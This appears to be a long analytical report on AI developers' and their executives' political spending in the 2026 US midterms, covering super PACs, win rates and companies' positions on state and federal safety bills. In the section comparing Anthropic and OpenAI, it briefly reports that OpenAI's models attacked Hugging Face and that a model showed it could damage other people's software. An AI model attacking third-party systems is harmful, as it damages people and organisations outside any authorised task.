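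OpenAI's claim to be separate from Leading the Future is weaker than its claim to have given the group no money. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the super PAC and its affiliates. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto to help lead it, and neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked. OpenAI says Lehane was consulted at the start and has no involvement now. He told reporters in 2026 that he disliked some of the group's tactics.

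The two organisations' positions also moved closer together that spring. After OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audit bill, SB 315, Build American AI supported it too, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act. This is not good evidence that OpenAI was in charge, because Build American AI, as quoted by Gizmodo, warned that the Illinois bill's outside audits might become "politicized or ineffective". Those audits were the bill's main addition to earlier state laws.

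Brockman made it harder to separate his politics from his job. He told WIRED that his donations served OpenAI's mission, which he called "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. He and his wife had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., the pro-Trump super PAC. In September 2026 Brockman signed the White House safety accord for OpenAI while a group he had funded was spending millions on candidates who opposed restrictions on AI.

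The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million in total, according to the super PAC (Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). On 30 September The New York Times reported that they would not pay the second half. Greg Brockman told staff that the group had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The super PAC kept the first $25 million, although some later coverage gives the impression that he took money back.

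Pressure from employees seems to have been the main cause. According to Emarat Al Youm, staff warned in leaked messages from OpenAI's internal Slack that the donations were damaging the company's reputation and could drive skilled people to competitors such as Anthropic. Staff seem to have changed how an executive spent his own money, which his duties to OpenAI's mission did not clearly cover, but only after they had objected for months while the first donation paid for campaigns.

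Some OpenAI employees gave money to the side opposing Brockman, the company's president. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that by the end of March 2026, OpenAI employees had made 162 donations directly to campaigns, worth more than $300,000, and Anthropic employees had made 302, worth more than $880,000. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI appeared to work on safety. These sums are much smaller than Brockman's donations, but a campaign can spend direct gifts on its own staff and events, which it cannot do with a super PAC's money. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, also concluded that OpenAI workers' donations were closer to Anthropic's politics than to Brockman's.

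OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman gave nothing and became more sceptical of the spending. In June he said he had no plans to donate in 2026 and would love to see money out of politics, but he defended people in his industry who did give. If competitors were using money "to gang up on us", he said, "we have to be able to fight back" (Birnbaum (2026), *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform*). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan (2026)) reported that by October he thought AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was judging whether the spending was effective, not criticising Leading the Future's aims.

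### Meta and the smaller groups

Meta has used company money for elections more openly than any other main developer. It announced $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project, which works on state races, and $20 million for a super PAC in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Some reports describe a single Meta super PAC with about $65 million, the sum of these two amounts. Meta has also funded a super PAC in Texas and shares another with Google that focuses on California's legislature (WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026)).

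Meta's choice to spend on state races makes sense for a company that wants fewer state AI laws, because state legislators write them. Committees that work only on state elections generally do not report to the Federal Election Commission, so most published totals of the AI industry's political spending leave out much of what Meta spent.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have traditional corporate PACs, which collect donations from employees and give limited amounts to candidates of both parties. Like the lobbying totals, these contributions show little about the companies' views on AI safety.

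Two Democratic organisers launched the Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future, with money from technology workers, trade unions and parents. It had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million, according to Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*. In October it planned to spend $1.2 million against three candidates Leading the Future had backed (Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

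Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit aligned with President Trump, said it would spend more than $100 million to support candidates who favour deregulation. David Sacks, the White House adviser who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, championed the group, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. The group does not disclose its donors.

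Elon Musk gives much more to political causes than Brockman or Amodei. But he gives his own money, mainly to support Republicans rather than to change AI rules, so his donations are poor evidence of what xAI wants from a safety law.

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount | Available for election campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action, a nonprofit | $40 million | No, according to Anthropic |
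| Dario Amodei | Personal | Public First super PAC | $1 million | Yes |
| OpenAI | Company | None known | None known | Not applicable |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million; a second $25 million withdrawn | Yes |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Personal, possibly with their firm | Leading the Future | $50 million | Yes |
| Meta | Company | American Technology Excellence Project and a California super PAC | $65 million announced | Yes, in state races |
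| Google | Company | California super PAC shared with Meta | Unknown | Yes, in state races |

Meta and Google, both ordinary corporations, are the only main developers known to have put company money into super PACs. OpenAI is not known to have done so, but its president and two of its investors provided nearly all the funding for Leading the Future's main committee.

### Pledged, raised and spent

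The groups' own fundraising totals are much larger than the amounts in their federal filings.

| Group and date | What the group claimed or reporters credited it with | What federal filings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, end of 2025 | $125 million for the whole network | $50.3 million received by the main super PAC |
| Leading the Future, later in 2026 | More than $140 million by October | Nearly $76 million received by the main super PAC by 30 June |
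| Public First Action, 30 June 2026 | More than $80 million | About $15 million passed to its super PACs |
| Guardrails Alliance, June 2026 | About $5 million | $0.7 million received by 30 June |

Much of the difference is money that donors had promised but not yet paid. Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026) described Leading the Future's $125 million as "commitments", although other outlets reported it as money raised. The figure probably included a second $25 million from the Brockmans, which they never paid, and another $25 million that Andreessen and Horowitz paid in 2026. It is unclear whether the October total still included the Brockmans' pledge.

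Leading the Future said its network had $70 million in the bank at the start of 2026, but the committees that file with the Federal Election Commission reported a total of only $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). If both figures are right, the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, probably held most of the remaining $20 million. The super PAC had given it only $5 million, so at least $15 million would have come from donors the public cannot identify.

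Adding up the committees' receipts can also overstate the total. In the second quarter of 2026, Leading the Future gave $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission. Those committees report the transfers as receipts, so a reader who adds the three together counts $20 million twice. The same double counting can occur with the Public First super PAC's $3.3 million transfer to Jobs and Democracy.

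Spending is easier to establish because super PACs must report their independent expenditures. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries. By the end of the elections, AI super PACs of all kinds had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker Tech Influence Watch. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left. If its network had actually received $140 million, it would have spent about $120 million, far more than that $79 million total. Spending on state races, policy advertisements and staff could explain some of the gap, and unpaid pledges could explain the rest.

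### What undisclosed money hides

Public First's super PACs relied heavily on anonymous donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated in April that Public First Action had passed the super PACs at least $5.5 million. In the next quarter, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million more to Jobs and Democracy. If the group respected Anthropic's restriction, none of this money came from Anthropic, and the public cannot tell who supplied it. Carson told CNBC that his donors included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, but he did not name them or say how much they gave.

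The secrecy makes it harder to judge donors' motives. A researcher who fears a catastrophe and an investor who hopes regulation will hurt OpenAI could both give to Public First Action, and voters would see only the group's name. Transformer found it ironic that a group campaigning for AI companies to be more transparent would hide its own donors. Leading the Future's super PACs did name their donors.

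Unlike Leading the Future, Build American AI can praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI without naming its donors, provided it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat". It must report the total it raised to the Internal Revenue Service once a year, but that figure will not show whether any AI developer contributed.

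## What the election money was spent on and how the candidates fared

Leading the Future and Public First fought their most expensive contest in the June 2026 primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where one of the candidates had written a frontier safety law. After that, both networks largely stayed out of close races.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

Jerrold Nadler, first elected to Congress in 1992, did not run again in New York's 12th District. The district is so safely Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides who represents it. In February, Nadler endorsed Micah Lasher, a state Assembly member and one of eight Democrats in the race, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*. Lasher's main rival was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly.

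Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that three AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million in total supporting him, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Lasher was expected to win and had received $10 million in support from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg.

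Lasher won with 39.0% of the vote to Bores's 35.0%, according to unofficial results in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026), with 94% of scanners reporting. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came third with 10.8%.

Leading the Future had kept the RAISE Act's best-known author out of Congress. It had also shown other politicians that writing such a law could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising. But the winner held similar views. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". (Neither company is known to have paid for the campaign directly.)

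Public First's candidate came close to winning, and another supporter of the RAISE Act won. But Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade association Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. It failed to do that despite spending nearly twice as much as its opponent.

Encode's Nathan Calvin thought Leading the Future had helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group intervened and that the backlash had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Bores may well have gained from the publicity, but he also had $19 million of supportive spending, and it is impossible to tell from the result how much each helped. Calvin also noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto responded only that the group would keep backing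 candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

### Advertisements that rarely mentioned AI

Many voters who saw the networks' advertisements would not have known that AI policy was the reason for them. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent about $372,000 showing an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement did not mention AI explicitly, and came closest when it praised his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

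NBC News Clone's *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, a copy of an NBC News report on the first primaries, described the advertisements as "about everything except AI". The committees' names, such as Jobs and Democracy, did not indicate a connection to AI either. A report republished by News Times (2026) described the advertisements' text as so generic that AI might almost have written it.

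Some advertisements did mention AI. In Kansas, a conservative AI group called Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement for Senator Roger Marshall that promoted AI and warned that two left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. Marshall lost. Public First Action's advertisement about Josh Gottheimer also mentioned AI safeguards. The share of advertisements that mentioned AI is hard to calculate because even the collection in Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026) does not cover all digital advertising. The group campaigns against the technology industry's influence.

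The networks had good reason to talk about issues other than AI. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other. In a Republican primary, an advertisement about a candidate's loyalty to Trump would probably win more votes than one about incident reports. But a win based on such advertising does not show that voters share the donors' views on AI.

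### Safe seats and the loss in South Carolina

Leading the Future concentrated on primaries. It spent $27.38 million on them because it thought it could do more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. In one round it promised $1.5 million to three Republicans, each facing challengers from his own party in a district that Fox News called reliably Republican. The primary usually decides who holds a safe seat, so a group that wants to influence the result has to spend before it.

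Public First used the same approach in North Carolina. One of its super PACs spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, against a progressive challenger. After the Illinois primaries in March, Fortune (2026) carried a report that AI and cryptocurrency companies had "spent big and lost often".

Both networks then spent little on the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October, although its network had reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A shortage of money therefore cannot explain the low spending. Leading the Future's final general-election total was about $10 million, mostly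 in safe seats.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and the threat of automation. On this explanation, the networks stayed out of close races to avoid hurting the candidates they liked. But they would have spent in much the same pattern if they preferred primaries, so the spending figures alone do not show that they feared voters.

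South Carolina was the main exception. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million to help Senator Darline Graham, a Republican whom President Trump had picked for the race. Stan reported that she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Graham received 46.5% of the vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

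This bet probably looked much safer at first. Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and in September Leading the Future included the state, along with Louisiana, Mississippi and South Dakota, in a $2 million plan to support Republican Senate candidates. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Building the Future entered the race only in the last weeks, when it had become close.

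Two candidates who had written state AI laws won House seats with Public First's help. Scott Wiener won in California after the network gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel, who helped write the AI law that his state later replaced, beat the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Public First had spent $600,000 against Evans, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Most of the figures below come from the TechCrunch summaries and the race reports by Molly White, who runs Tech Influence Watch, the tracker of AI and cryptocurrency money.

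| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: about $8 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a linked super PAC: $4.8 million for Graham | Graham lost |
| California, Wiener's House race | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener | Wiener won |
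| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Evans | Evans lost to Rutinel |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for the Republican Aaron Flint. Guardrails Alliance: reportedly over $1 million against him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
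| Florida, governor | Leading the Future: over $2 million for the Republican Byron Donalds | Donalds won |

Fox News had called the Montana seat reliably Republican, but White still listed it as undecided the day after the election. The result in California's 34th District also came late, and Representative Jimmy Gomez lost after the Guardrails Alliance spent heavily against him.

Democrats did well nearly everywhere in November, and the president's party typically loses seats in midterm elections, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* pointed out. The defeats of Graham, Flint and Buckhout therefore don't show that AI money hurt the Republicans who received it, since they might have lost without it. For the same reason, Public First cannot take much credit for Rutinel's victory over a Republican incumbent. Gomez's defeat is harder to attribute to the national mood because he is a Democrat.

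### Reading the win rates

Soon after the election, Bloomberg counted 41 winners (85%) among the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future had backed. Public First had 10 winners out of 17 (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, so its total could rise to 43.

These percentages are weak evidence of either group's influence. A committee could report the same 41 victories out of 48 if it backed 40 candidates who were certain to win and eight in close races, and only one of the eight won. It would have lost seven of the eight races where its money might have mattered. Bloomberg noted that Leading the Future had backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI.

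Backing favourites can greatly inflate a super PAC's win rate. The cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to the losing side.

White also calculated on 4 November that AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then. That figure is a poor measure of the AI networks because cryptocurrency money dominated several of the races, including Ohio's, where it totalled $64 million. The figure also combines groups with opposing aims, so Rutinel's victory counted as a win for AI money even though Leading the Future is unlikely to have welcomed it.

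A win rate by candidate also counts each candidate equally, however much was spent on them. Public First reported spending more than $63 million, or about $3.7 million for each candidate it backed, while Leading the Future spent $54 million, or about $1.1 million each. Leading the Future's win rate probably leaves out its best-known success, the campaign against Bores, because the group is not known to have backed any of his rivals.

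### Why the published totals differ

News reports give very different figures for what the AI industry spent on the elections. Several of them are correct but measure different things.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $37 million | The two networks' spending up to June | News Times |
| $50.7 million | The two networks' spending on congressional primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
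| About $117 million | Bloomberg's totals for the two networks, added together | NDTV Profit |
| About $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

The forum post *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* gives yet another figure, about $185 million, for the money AI companies and their investors had put into political committees. That total includes money the committees had not yet spent.

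The $38 million gap between the third and fourth rows matters most. The $79 million covers only super PACs' reported spending for or against congressional candidates, while Bloomberg's figure for Public First comes from the group itself. Sledge's and TechCrunch's numbers together imply that Public First spent about $23 million on congressional primaries, and it did little in the general election. Much of its $63 million must therefore have gone elsewhere, perhaps to its nonprofit's policy advertising, state races and other groups' committees.

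Leading the Future's $54 million is also well above the roughly $37 million it spent on the primaries and general election combined. Its support for Donalds in a Florida state race accounts for some of the difference.

Totals for a single race vary too. Sledge counted $21.3 million spent for and against Bores by the two main networks, while Rogelberg's $27 million included other committees that supported him. In South Carolina, White found nearly $4.1 million spent for Graham, while Stan found $4.8 million. Such gaps may arise because the counts were made on different dates. According to Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*, a tracker can lack the latest spending until committees file their reports.

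### Whether the money changed any proposals

There is no documented case of a legislator dropping or weakening a safety bill because of the networks' spending. Several politicians disappointed the groups that paid for their advertisements. Donalds publicly supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after the election.

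Other politicians also took positions that their backers would have welcomed. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported with nearly $600,000, stressed the importance of preserving American innovation in federal legislation. Foushee promised to work for federal transparency and accountability rules. But she already co-chaired a commission on AI when Public First supported her, so the group probably chose her for her views. Panetta may also have held his views before Leading the Future supported him.

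In Utah, the White House unsuccessfully pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He campaigned against AI super PACs, won a seat in the state Senate in June and told Axios he would keep working on the issue. In Congress, Lori Trahan changed her position on the FRONTIER Act after the election, but her party's new majorities are a more obvious reason than either network's spending.

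The networks may still have discouraged some legislators from proposing safety bills. White told NPR before the New York primary that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). If a state senator read about Bores and decided not to write a safety bill, nobody else would know. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thought members of Congress would now fear voters more than AI money. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

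Leading the Future can get some of what it wants without a majority in Congress. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A few friendly senators can therefore help block or dilute a bill even if most of their colleagues support it.

### Donors' aims in the campaign records

The campaign against Bores is the best evidence that Leading the Future's spending had a policy aim. The group used about 29% of its primary money to oppose this one state legislator, whom it targeted because he had sponsored a frontier safety law. Public First's support for Bores, Wiener and Rutinel, who all wrote state AI laws, is similar evidence of a policy aim. By contrast, a gift to a safe incumbent with no record on AI shows only that a group wanted good relations with a member of Congress.

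Even the money spent against Bores does not show what law Leading the Future would accept. Donors might have opposed him because they wanted no safety rules, or because they wanted Congress to write them instead of New York. Filings record the candidate, the amount and the date, but not the policy a donor wanted.

It can also be hard to tell what the money bought. According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

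Donors may also dislike how a committee uses their money. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from the committee in October and said he would not give again, though the filings still list his gift.

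## Comparing the record with corporate form

Seven American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) could have taken a position on each of the main proposals since 2024. The table below lists each developer's known actions on these proposals and its legal form at the time. It leaves out the RAISE Act, which Anthropic and OpenAI supported only after New York's governor weakened it, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which put few duties on developers.

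The trade association CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed SB 315, the Illinois audit bill, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither company is known to have commented on the bill in its own name.

| Developer | Legal form then | Position | Before the outcome? | Cost to the developer | Private lobbying and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047, August 2024** | | | | | |
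| Anthropic | PBC with Trust | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Yes | New legal risk | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit-controlled | Opposed | Yes | None | Had lobbyists on the bill; their requests are unknown |
| Google | Ordinary | Oppose unless amended | Yes | None | Unknown |
| Meta | Ordinary | "Concerns" | Yes | None | Agreed: AI Alliance favoured a veto |
| Microsoft | Ordinary | Neutral | Yes | None | Unknown |
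| Amazon | Ordinary | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Ordinary | Musk supported it | Yes | Duties on its own models | Unknown |
| **Moratorium, mid-2025** | | | | | |
| Anthropic | PBC with Trust | Opposed | Yes | Anger at the White House | Agreed: lobbied Congress against it |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit-controlled | Argued for preemption | Yes | None | Agreed: reportedly pressed Congress again in August |
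| Meta | Ordinary | Wanted preemption | Yes | None | Agreed: reportedly lobbied for the ban |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Ordinary | Quiet about the ban | Not applicable | None | Reportedly lobbied for the ban |
| xAI | Ordinary | None known | Not applicable | Unknown | Unknown |
| **EU Code of Practice, mid-2025** | | | | | |
| Anthropic | PBC with Trust | Signed | No, the Act was law | Checks by the regulator | Unknown |
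| OpenAI | Nonprofit-controlled | Signed | No | Checks by the regulator | Had lobbied for a lighter Act |
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Ordinary | Signed | No | Checks by the regulator | Google and Microsoft had lobbied for a lighter Act; Amazon unknown |
| Meta | Ordinary | Refused | No | Possibly more scrutiny | Agreed: had lobbied for a lighter Act |
| xAI | Ordinary | Signed one chapter | No | Checks on that chapter | Unknown |
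| **SB 53, August to September 2025** | | | | | |
| Anthropic | PBC with Trust | Endorsed | Yes | Small in law, larger in politics | Divided: TechNet opposed it |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit-controlled | Sought an exemption | Yes | None | Agreed: TechNet opposed it |
| Meta | Ordinary | Mild praise | No | None | Divided: TechNet and CCIA opposed it |
| Google, Amazon | Ordinary | Silent | Not applicable | None | TechNet and CCIA opposed it |
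| Microsoft, xAI | Ordinary | Silent | Not applicable | None | Unknown |
| **Illinois SB 3444, April 2026** | | | | | |
| Anthropic | PBC with Trust | Opposed | Yes | Gave up a liability shield | Unknown |
| OpenAI | PBC under Foundation | Supported; rejected the shield in May | Yes | None at first | Agreed at first: the bill was its initiative |
| Other five | Ordinary | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
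| **Illinois SB 315, May 2026** | | | | | |
| Anthropic | PBC with Trust | Supported | Yes | Annual audits | Unclear: TechNet objected |
| OpenAI | PBC under Foundation | Supported | Yes | Annual audits | Unclear: TechNet objected |
| Google, Meta, Amazon | Ordinary | None known | Not applicable | None | CCIA opposed it |
| Microsoft, xAI | Ordinary | None known | Not applicable | None | Unknown |
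| **Federal rules, June to September 2026** | | | | | |
| Anthropic | PBC with Trust | Asked for a power to block models | Yes | High if enacted | Unknown |
| OpenAI | PBC under Foundation | Asked for mandatory tests and audits | Yes | Moderate if enacted | Divided: its president funded Leading the Future |
| Other five | Ordinary | None known in their own names | Not applicable | Unknown | Unknown |

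### Applying the four tests

Only Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium clearly passes all four tests of substance. The company took the opposite side from OpenAI and Meta, spoke before the Senate voted, angered an administration it was trying to sell to, and lobbied privately for the position it took publicly. The anger had other causes too. Albergotti reported that White House staff resented an Anthropic adviser's efforts against a deal to send American AI technology to Gulf states, and disliked Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

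Musk's support for SB 1047 is nearly as strong an example, although xAI was an ordinary corporation by then. He backed the bill before it was vetoed, and xAI would have had to comply with it. It is unknown whether xAI's private lobbying matched his public support.

In its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic took a different position from OpenAI on the same text, but Amodei did not go as far as asking Governor Newsom to sign the bill. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is weaker evidence that it would accept a burden, and a trade association it belonged to fought the bill. OpenAI accepted a real burden when it supported the Illinois audits before the outcome was certain. But in the same months, $25 million from its president was helping to pay for Leading the Future's campaign against the sponsor of the RAISE Act.

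A company can fail the fourth test only if it has taken public positions that reports of its private lobbying could contradict, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon took very few.

### A calculation with seven companies

Of the seven developers, only Anthropic backed SB 53 before it passed. Two of the seven, Anthropic and OpenAI, were mission-bound at the time. If legal form made no difference and each company was equally likely to be the one supporter, there would still be a 2/7 (0.29) chance that the supporter was mission-bound.

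Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time before they call it evidence of an effect. With one supporter among these seven companies, no outcome could meet that standard. Chance would produce even the outcome most favourable to the theory, which is the one that happened, more than 5% of the time.

The result is still some evidence that a mission makes support more likely. Suppose a mission made each mission-bound developer five times as likely as each ordinary corporation to be the supporter. The probability that the supporter is mission-bound would then be 10/15, or 0.67, about 2.3 times the probability by chance. Someone who initially thought this effect and no effect were equally likely should now give the effect a probability of about 70%. But the same calculation applies to any other trait that Anthropic and OpenAI share and the rest lack, such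 as earning nearly all their money from AI models.

The figure also depends on getting the dates right. If xAI had still counted as mission-bound in September 2025, as OpenAI assumed in May, the probability would be 3/7, or 0.43.

The pattern looks stronger on the Illinois audit bill, SB 315, where the two developers known to have supported it were both mission-bound. If two of the seven companies were picked at random, the chance of getting that pair would be 1 in 21, or just under 0.05. That would meet the usual threshold for statistical significance if SB 315 had been chosen as the test in advance, but a low figure is much easier to find when the bill is picked afterwards from half a dozen proposals. On SB 1047, the clearest supporter was an ordinary corporation. The two companies' decisions on SB 315 also weren't independent, since OpenAI endorsed the bill weeks after Anthropic had publicly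 attacked OpenAI's position on the liability shield.

There are too few cases to measure the effect of a mission, but one exception is enough to disprove a universal claim. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 shows that a mission does not guarantee support for a safety bill, and Musk's endorsement of the bill shows that a company's leader may support one even if the company has no mission.

### The published ratings

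In the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside reviewers grade nine companies from A to F in six areas, which is a finer scale than support or silence. The nine do not include Microsoft or Amazon.

| Developer | Status | Information sharing | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mission-bound | B+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | Mission-bound | B- | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary | B- | C- | C |
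| Meta | Ordinary | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Ordinary | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Ordinary | D- | F | F |

Lobbying on safety rules counts only as one of ten indicators under information sharing, along with others such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. A developer could therefore oppose every safety bill and still earn a fair grade for openness. In their comments, the reviewers discussed lobbying separately from openness. They credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on policy and found OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile to safety regulation.

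The governance grades can't help show whether legal form changes behaviour, because the reviewers count legal form when they award them. The information-sharing grades are more useful. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B-, although a charity controls OpenAI and a listed corporation owns Google DeepMind. The ordinary corporations' grades range from B- to D-.

The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, a week before Anthropic proposed letting the government block models and well before OpenAI asked California for a stricter law. Reviewers chose their own weights within each area, and their individual grades are confidential. They relied largely on public material and a survey that xAI and Mistral did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

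One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads Encode, which sponsored SB 53 and received a subpoena from OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute chose its panelists partly for their lack of conflicts of interest, but Revanur has a fairly direct one concerning OpenAI's lobbying. The index is also inconsistent on SB 53. Its findings include OpenAI's opposition to the bill, but its evidence sheet lists "no public stance", an entry carried over from the winter edition. The RAISE Act entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are still "N/A", months after both companies welcomed the law.

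### Anthropic and OpenAI

Formal control by a mission-minded body did not make OpenAI friendlier to safety rules than Anthropic in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's nonprofit board governed the whole business, while Anthropic's Trust had chosen only a minority of Anthropic's directors. Yet OpenAI opposed the first bill and tried to escape the second.

The two companies differed in more than their charters. Investor.bg's *Докато се бори с конкуренцията от OpenAI*, which relays a CNBC report from October 2025, describes OpenAI as the leader among consumers and Claude as especially popular with businesses. Business customers may value a supplier's reputation for caution more than users of a free chatbot do. OpenAI also had more to lose in Washington. The day after his inauguration in January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank planned to invest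 billions in American data centres. Anthropic had no comparable project with the White House.

By mid-2026 both companies wanted binding rules, and events had given them new reasons to want them. Anthropic's Mythos had shown in April what a model could do to other people's software, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. The government had also started to restrict models without a law written for the purpose, beginning with two of Anthropic's in June. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Both companies therefore had reason to prefer a statute with set procedures.

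### Google and Meta

Google and Meta are both listed companies whose founders control the votes, and they earn most of their revenue from advertising. They disagreed publicly over Europe's code, and of the two, only Google asked in 2025 for a national framework along with preemption. Their positions on state bills were closer than their public statements suggest, since CCIA opposed SB 53 and SB 315 on behalf of both.

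Google sells access to its models, while Meta gave its models away. That difference explains Meta's objections to liability in SB 1047 better than anything in its charter.

Meta's AI leadership also changed in 2025, when Alexandr Wang took charge and Yann LeCun, one of the industry's best-known critics of warnings about extinction, left in November. The company has since widened its safety framework to cover more catastrophic risks, and the reviewers moved it from sixth place to fourth. Meta's legal form stayed the same throughout. Its trade association still opposed the Illinois audits in May 2026, so the new leaders seem to have changed the company's safety practice sooner than its lobbying.

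Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has said he would support a pause in frontier development. He does not control Google, however, and the reviewers described the company as "largely uncooperative on policy".

### OpenAI and xAI, before and after

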